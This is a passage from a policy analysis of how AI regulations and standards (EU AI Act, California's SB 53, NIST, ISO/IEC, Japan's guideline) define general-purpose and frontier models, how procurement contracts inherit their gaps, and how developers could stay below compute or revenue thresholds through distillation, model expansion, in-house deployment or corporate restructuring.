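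This advice works well for a department that wants to answer letters faster. It is much less useful for a department buying a licence for every member of staff. "Our staff spend too long on paperwork" describes a real problem, but almost any chatbot would address it, and it doesn't identify which uses are risky. Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* scheduled an update of the Playbook's section on buying AI for April 2026. The update's stated aims were transparency and ethical standards, and did not include definitions.

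### Japan's guideline

Japan's Digital Agency issued its guideline on buying and using generative AI in May 2025. The guideline covers government systems that include a large language model for producing text, but not systems that only generate images. It sets no minimum for compute or parameters, so it also covers small language models.

Ministries then judge whether a project is high-risk. They consider who will use the system, what kind of work it is for, whether it will learn from confidential or personal data, and whether an official will check its answers before anyone relies on them. They do not consider how capable the underlying model is. A frontier model that drafts internal minutes could therefore be rated less risky than a small model that answers citizens' questions about benefits without a human check.

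A general assistant has to be rated by its planned uses, and the ministry also sets rules for how staff may use it. If staff find a new use, such as screening grant applications, the original rating is no longer very informative. Somebody has to notice the change and reassess the system.

Japan has supported a capability test elsewhere. It chaired the G7 in 2023, when the group's Hiroshima Process produced guidance for "the most advanced AI systems". Schwab and colleagues call this the first multilateral text to define its scope by capability. The two approaches are compatible because they address different risks. The Hiroshima guidance is for developers, whose best models may create new dangers. A ministry buying a chatbot mostly has to worry about wrong answers and leaked data, which even a weak model can cause.

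### ISO/IEC vocabulary and certificates

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989. The 2022 edition defines "general AI" as a type of system that handles a broad range of tasks with satisfactory performance. It contrasts this with "narrow AI", which focuses on a specific problem. It has no entry for a general-purpose AI model in the EU's sense.

The standard's definition sounds close to the EU's, but the standard also gives "artificial general intelligence" as another name for general AI. Its drafters finished before ChatGPT came out and regarded the systems of their day as narrow. A lawyer would probably conclude from the definition's wording that today's chatbots are general AI, but could conclude from the surrounding discussion that the term describes something nobody had built when the standard was written.

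The standard's basic entry for "model" doesn't help either, because it includes physical representations and would therefore cover a plastic model of a bridge. A separate entry covers machine learning models.

The amendment on generative AI brings the terminology closer to current products. But like Singapore's framework, it deals with AI that creates new content, so a buyer who wants to identify broadly capable products would still have to add a test of generality.

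ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, keeping records and correcting problems. Auditors certify the organisation's management system, so they do not have to decide whether a particular model is general-purpose. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, but a firm that uses AI only to sort invoices could also get one.

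A certificate gives a public buyer evidence that a supplier has working procedures, but it does not show that a model is safe or accurate. The supplier chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that the scope includes the product on offer.

### NIST's definitions

The American standards institute NIST published a profile on generative AI in July 2024 to accompany its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content, a definition taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The Korean AI Basic Act uses very similar wording.

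NIST then narrows the term in its profile, generally using "generative AI" to mean generative foundation models, though it notes that not all generative AI is based on them. This is sensible for a guide to risks, but it could confuse anyone who copies only the definition. That definition alone would include a tool that only makes cartoon portraits, although NIST was mainly writing about models like GPT and Claude.

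NIST also took its definition of dual-use foundation models from the executive order, including the minimum of tens of billions of parameters. It uses the same category in a companion document on secure software development and in draft guidance on preventing misuse, which it revised in January 2025. In the draft, NIST advises developers to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before training it, for instance by comparing it with existing models. This partly addresses the main drawback of capability tests, that their results come late. But an estimate is much easier to dispute than a FLOP count, and the guidance is voluntary.

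When Trump revoked the order, NIST's published documents kept the definitions they had taken from it.

### Why the EU relies on a Code of Practice

In the EU, authorities presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the *harmonised standard* for that requirement. The European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Under the AI Act, they can cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems.

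The Commission made its main request for standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act. The request listed ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, all for high-risk systems. The two bodies' joint committee has been drafting these standards, and its draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. The committee does not appear to have produced a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

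The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, before a harmonised standard was ready. Until one exists, the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in less than a year, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025, eight days before its guidelines on which models are covered, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*.

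The Code uses the Act's definitions of the class of models rather than its own, and describes how providers can meet their duties. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, go through the Code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. For example, companies that sign must keep each version of their model documentation for ten years and, within 14 days, give companies that build on the model the information they need.

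The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It adds something like a capability test by requiring developers to define tiers of risk and decide which are acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must not release it, or must restrict or withdraw it until the risk is low enough. Because this test applies only after a model has been classified as having systemic risk, it can't bring in a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. Developers also propose the tiers themselves, though the AI Office can see their reasoning.

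Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and gives a company less certainty than following a harmonised standard would, because it does not create the same presumption of compliance. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both companies have the same legal duties as other providers but must show in some other way that they meet them.

### How a contract inherits a definition's gaps

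When the first version of the EU clauses came out in 2023, Sanchez-Graells warned that they would act as a "conveyor belt", carrying the AI Act's shortcomings into public contracts. The same can happen with a technical standard.

Suppose a public health laboratory wants an AI assistant for its scientists and worries that someone could misuse it to make a virus more dangerous. Its contract requires the supplier to share the results of biological-weapons tests for any "dual-use foundation model", as defined in NIST's 2024 profile. The supplier offers a model with 70 billion parameters and a cheaper one with 8 billion, distilled from the first.

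The laboratory buys the cheaper model. Because 8 billion is less than "tens of billions", the definition does not cover the model and the supplier does not have to provide test results. The smaller model may have kept much of the larger one's knowledge of biology, so the contract fails in the kind of case the laboratory was worried about.

The laboratory had no reason to copy the order's minimum. It is already negotiating with the supplier and could have asked for test results for whichever model it bought.

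Citing "the latest version" of NIST's document instead of the 2024 one would broaden the contract's coverage if NIST later removed the minimum. But NIST could also narrow the definition without the laboratory's agreement, and the laboratory would then lose protection it had paid for.

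## How developers can stay outside a definition

The supplier in the laboratory example fell outside the contract's definition by accident, because its customer chose the cheaper model. A developer could also stay outside a definition deliberately, by building a model differently or by changing how it sells the model and organises the company.

No developer is publicly known to have trained a model below a threshold, or divided a company, to escape an AI law. This is weak evidence that none has, since a company that did so probably wouldn't announce it. But developers also have a commercial reason to train efficiently. At $2 per chip-hour, cutting a training run from 10^26 to 10^25 operations saves about $126 million. Cost is enough to explain the amount of compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and for the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The best-documented method is a licence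 that excludes the European Union, but the motive is unclear there too.

Developers can stay outside a definition by forbidding certain uses, embedding a model in a larger product, or combining several small models. They also have four main technical methods and three commercial ones.

### Adding training to an existing model

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the four technical routes. All its cases are hypothetical, and some concern the 2023 federal order, which no longer applies.

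The simplest method is to divide training into stages. The federal order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. A developer could have trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, added 4 × 10^25 of fine-tuning on general data, and argued that neither stage passed 10^26. That argument fails under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which both use cumulative totals.

In the EU, if two companies train a model in turn, it may still cross the threshold for presuming systemic risk without either having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total, 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold. But the second company has used slightly less than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's one-third rule it probably isn't the provider of the new model. The first company isn't responsible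 for an independent company's modification.

The first company can't hire the second to do this, because the European Commission treats training done on a provider's behalf as part of the same model's development. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the second company had changed the model significantly. Another drawback is that the first company has to hand its model to a business it doesn't control.

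Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They start from published training results in which 14.4 percent more compute reduced a model's prediction error by about 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement they could distinguish from chance. Under their rule, the second company's training would count because its compute is 32 percent of the original.

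But 15 percent looks too high for current methods. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5 percent more compute, and R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a hard mathematics contest. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved a language model's performance with at most 1 percent more compute.

### Expanding a smaller model

In *model expansion*, a developer adds untrained parameters to a small trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. The studies that Pistillo and Villalobos cite found that this took 20 to 76 percent less training than starting from scratch.

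A developer could stay below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP by expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one. If the larger model would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch and expansion halves that, the total is 8 × 10^24. Counting cumulative compute doesn't prevent this, because that total already includes the smaller model's training.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold for expanded models, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24. This would penalise one efficient method but not others. A developer that saved just as much by cleaning its data would keep the higher threshold. There is also little evidence that expansion works as well for large models, since many of the reported savings come from experiments on small, older ones such as BERT and GPT-2. If expansion does work at the frontier, developers will use it whatever the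 law is, because it saves them money.

### Distillation and the teacher's work

In distillation, the larger model is called the *teacher* and the smaller one the *student*. Training the teacher can take much more computing than training the student, so the student's legal status may depend on whether the teacher's computing is included in the student's total.

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of private text generated by a teacher model. The teacher uses 1 trillion parameters for each token, and its own developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens.

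- Training the student takes 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12, or 10^25 FLOP.
- Training the teacher took 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What the law counts | Total (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.1 × 10^24 | No | No |
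| Also the teacher's writing | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Also the teacher's training | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Under the EU's guidelines, the developer of this student model has to count the compute the teacher used to write the training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The total is above 10^25 floating-point operations, so the developer must notify the Commission. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* says the Commission's draft guidelines favoured including teacher models. The final text left out the compute used to train them, which let many distilled models stay below the threshold.

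SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that generating it is data preparation rather than training. The argument makes no difference in this example, because the student is far below the threshold of 10^26 operations either way. With ten times as much text, training the student would take 2.1 × 10^25 operations and generating the text would take 10^26. The student would then be a frontier model only if California counted the operations used to generate the text.

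Curl suggests that the state may need to also count the compute used to train the teacher. Even the student in the original example would then be a frontier model. Curl accepts that this would be hard to do, since a developer may not know how much compute someone else used to train the teacher.

A developer could get the same student below the EU's threshold in at least two ways:

- **Reuse the text.** The teacher writes only 2 trillion tokens, and the student trains on each one two or three times. Writing now takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the total falls to 6.1 × 10^24. The student probably learns less from repeated text than it would from fresh text.
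- **Publish the text.** Generating public synthetic data doesn't count, so the total falls to 2.1 × 10^24. But competitors can then train on the same data.

Instead of generating new text, a teacher model can process existing text and give the student model its probabilities for each next word, which takes about as much computing as generating text. The guidelines don't specify whether those probabilities are synthetic data. The computing used to produce them probably counts, given the Commission's general rule that developers should include all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities.

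Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The first would cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, including a tiny model distilled from a frontier model to sort invoices. New York's deleted clause avoided this problem by requiring similar capabilities. The second would set the threshold for distilled models ten times lower. Their evidence that distillation cuts compute tenfold mostly compares the student's size with the teacher's, and a smaller student often loses some ability. In an experiment that compared models of equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

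### Several models in place of one

Suppose a developer trains three models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, one for coding, one for science and one for everything else. If it merges their parameters into a single model, the training compute of all three counts toward the merged model under the Commission's guidelines, and the total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold.

The developer could instead keep the models separate and write a small program that sends each question to the most suitable one. Customers would see one chatbot, but none of the three models behind it would have taken more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The guidelines add up the models' compute only when a developer combines their parameters, so none of the three would be presumed to carry systemic risk. The Commission could designate a model individually, but it might have trouble showing that any of the three, on its own,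 was as capable as the best models.

American state law might handle this better because it is loosely drafted. California and New York define an AI model as a kind of "system", so if the three models had each taken 4 × 10^25 operations to train, a regulator could argue that they and the program form one model trained with 1.2 × 10^26. Illinois doesn't define "model", so the argument would be weaker there.

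Training separate models wastes computing, because each one has to learn language and general knowledge. A question that needs both coding and science may also get a worse answer than one larger model would give.

### More computing for each answer

A developer can train a smaller model and let it work longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can replace about 99 percent of the training compute. Beyond that point the gains level off, except in mathematics and coding.

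No compute threshold counts the computing a model does at inference. *Beyond Training* notes that even a detailed proposal for measuring cumulative compute under the AI Act covers only training and leaves open how to enforce rules on inference. The EU's relative standard could still apply if the model's capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

The developer pays for this route with every answer. By the paper's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 for each token it writes, and one trained with 10^26 uses about 10^12. If the smaller model needs a thousand times its normal amount to keep up, the costs at $2 per chip-hour are:

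| | Training | One answer of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal effort | $140 million | $0.0014 |
| Smaller model, 1,000 times normal effort | $1.4 million | $0.14 |

The smaller model is cheaper for the first billion answers. A chatbot with 100 million daily users who each ask ten questions would reach that number in a day, so using the smaller model makes no sense for a mass-market product. It makes much more sense for a company that wants to solve a few thousand very hard problems, such as finding security flaws in software.

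Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. The main difficulty is that users often choose how long a model works on a task. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and the developer of an open-weight model wouldn't know whether a given user's copy was above it.

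### Keeping a model in-house

A developer could also keep its best model for its own staff. China's rules for public generative AI services exclude such a model by design. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers it.

*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, argues that unreleased models escape the EU AI Act's duties because those duties depend on a model being placed on the market. The article calls this a structural gap, because lawmakers wrote the Act with finished products in mind.

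Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies cannot assume in-house models are exempt. This matters in practice because OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives a detailed argument for covering such models:

1. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and this includes supplying a system for their own use.
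2. Staff rarely use a bare model. They use it as part of a system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files.
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

The same recital also leaves a gap by exempting a provider's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines follow this distinction. If a laboratory's personnel department in Dublin used an unreleased model to choose whom to dismiss, the law would cover the model. If a model only suggested research ideas that staff then checked, the law probably wouldn't cover it. A coding agent that wrote most of the software behind a public chatbot could fall either way, depending on how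 strictly a court reads "essential".

The Act has a separate exemption for systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals law, which treats laboratory work on less than a tonne a year differently from product development. On that reading, training a small model to study deception is scientific research, but using a powerful one to build the next commercial model is product development. A developer could argue for a broader reading by citing the EU's data protection law, whose recitals describe scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. The Court of Justice would have to choose between the two readings.

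A laboratory could also bar its staff in Europe from using the model or even its output, and then argue that nothing is in service in the EU. The argument might succeed, though the ban would be awkward for a company with European engineers.

SB 53 is much harder for developers to avoid because it applies even if they don't sell the model. A large frontier developer must manage catastrophic risks from using a model internally. The main requirement it avoids by keeping the model in-house is the transparency report.

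Companies use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. The AI Act hadn't yet been adopted, so OpenAI was not using the delay to avoid the Act's duties. A company that never releases a model gives up all the revenue from selling it, though that could be worthwhile if the model greatly speeds up the company's own research. The company could also use the hidden model to train another model and sell only that one.

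### Excluding the European Union

A developer outside the EU can refuse to supply the EU, but another company may still bring its model in. Suppose an American company supplies a model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. Under the Commission's guidelines, the American company is normally the provider and has the duties for the model. The Canadian firm becomes the provider instead if the American company has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in other companies' products.

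This moves the duties to a company that may know very little about how the model was trained. The Canadian firm probably can't claim the open-source exemption either, because a licence that forbids use in the EU doesn't count as open under the Act.

Tencent's licences for its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, and some also exclude the United Kingdom and South Korea. In 2024 Meta withheld the rights to its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, but let them use finished products that contained the models. Under the 2025 guidelines, an exclusion like Meta's would probably be too narrow to make someone else the provider.

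These licences don't prove that either company wanted to avoid the rules for general-purpose models. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation in general, and was also in a dispute over privacy law at the time. Tencent's terms also exclude Britain, which has no comparable AI statute, so the AI Act can't fully explain them.

Developers that exclude the EU lose a market of about 450 million people. Exclusion also works less well for finished systems than for models, because the Act can apply to a foreign system if people use its output in the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that a supplier may be unable to control where an output goes after it leaves the platform.

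### Dividing a company

California's strictest duties depend on revenue, so a developer might try to move its sales into a separate company. Suppose a developer that earns $900 million a year keeps training in one company, which earns $50 million in licence fees, and moves its chatbot to another, which earns $850 million.

Splitting a business into two companies doesn't keep a developer under SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold if the same people control both, because the threshold includes affiliates' revenue. The law counts companies as affiliates if one controls the other or if both are under common control. The owners would have to give up control of one company, and keeping an influential minority stake would lead to a dispute over whether they still controlled it.

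Splitting compute between affiliated companies to stay under SB 53's threshold seems easier than splitting revenue, because the law mentions affiliates only in the revenue test. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and its sister company adds another 6 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model because the total exceeds 10^26 operations, but neither company has used that many. Under the reading of SB 53 that exempts Airbnb, neither would be a frontier developer.

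A court might treat the two companies as one, or it might count everyone's training, which would be easier under the Illinois wording. The Commission's rule about training on a provider's behalf would probably prevent the same arrangement in the EU.

Developers currently seem to have little reason to do this. Each company would need its own contracts, accounts and managers, and investors would want to know which one owned the model. In return, the group would not have to publish a safety framework, which the leading laboratories already do voluntarily, and would avoid civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The incentive would be much stronger if a future law required a licence before release.

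### Remedies and their main objections

Cumulative counting stops developers from avoiding a definition by dividing one training process into parts, but regulators can't easily check the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction it examines has an independent technical way to confirm those figures, discover undisclosed training runs or detect avoidance through distillation. The EU is studying the problem, and the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU* covers the verification of both declared and undeclared training.

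Cumulative counting can also reach too many companies. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. If a law attributed all of the original training to everyone who modified a model, a hobbyist who made a small change could become responsible for a frontier model. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine thinks SB 53 is very unlikely to reach companies that only adapt a model, because their modifications could not realistically reach 10^26 operations. That fits the reading that counts only a company's own computing, but the same reading leaves the gap for sister companies. Adding affiliates' computing together would close that gap without covering the hobbyist.

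A capability test can serve as a backstop because it covers a dangerous model however its developer made it. The EU has two versions, the "exceptionally" clause for general-purpose models and the relative standard for systemic risk. The main objection is that the result comes late and depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails to find a security flaw in one attempt may find it in a thousand, and a developer has little reason to run the other 999 if success would bring new duties.

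Designation by a regulator can cover a case that the drafters didn't foresee, such as the model that two companies trained to 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. But the regulator has to know that the model exists, which is hard if the model is in-house, especially with the AI Office's small staff. Designation also gives officials discretion, which is dangerous without published criteria, as the American government's letter to Anthropic showed.

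Ball and Ramakrishnan propose **regulating the company instead of the model**. If a law covered developers according to their AI spending, most of the technical ways to stay outside the definition would no longer work. For example, a company that spends $3 billion a year and trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each has no frontier model under SB 53, but a spending test would cover it, along with any models it kept in-house.

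The main objection to a law that covers companies based on their AI spending is that, like any size condition, it would miss small companies with dangerous models. The law would also have to define AI spending, or it could cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software. And because a developer could stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among affiliates, the law would need a stronger affiliate rule than SB 53 has, one that adds up affiliates' spending as well as their revenue.

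A spending test is still harder to escape than a compute threshold for the companies it is meant to cover. A leading laboratory can train a better model with less compute, and usually wants to, but it can't easily keep its lead while spending very little.
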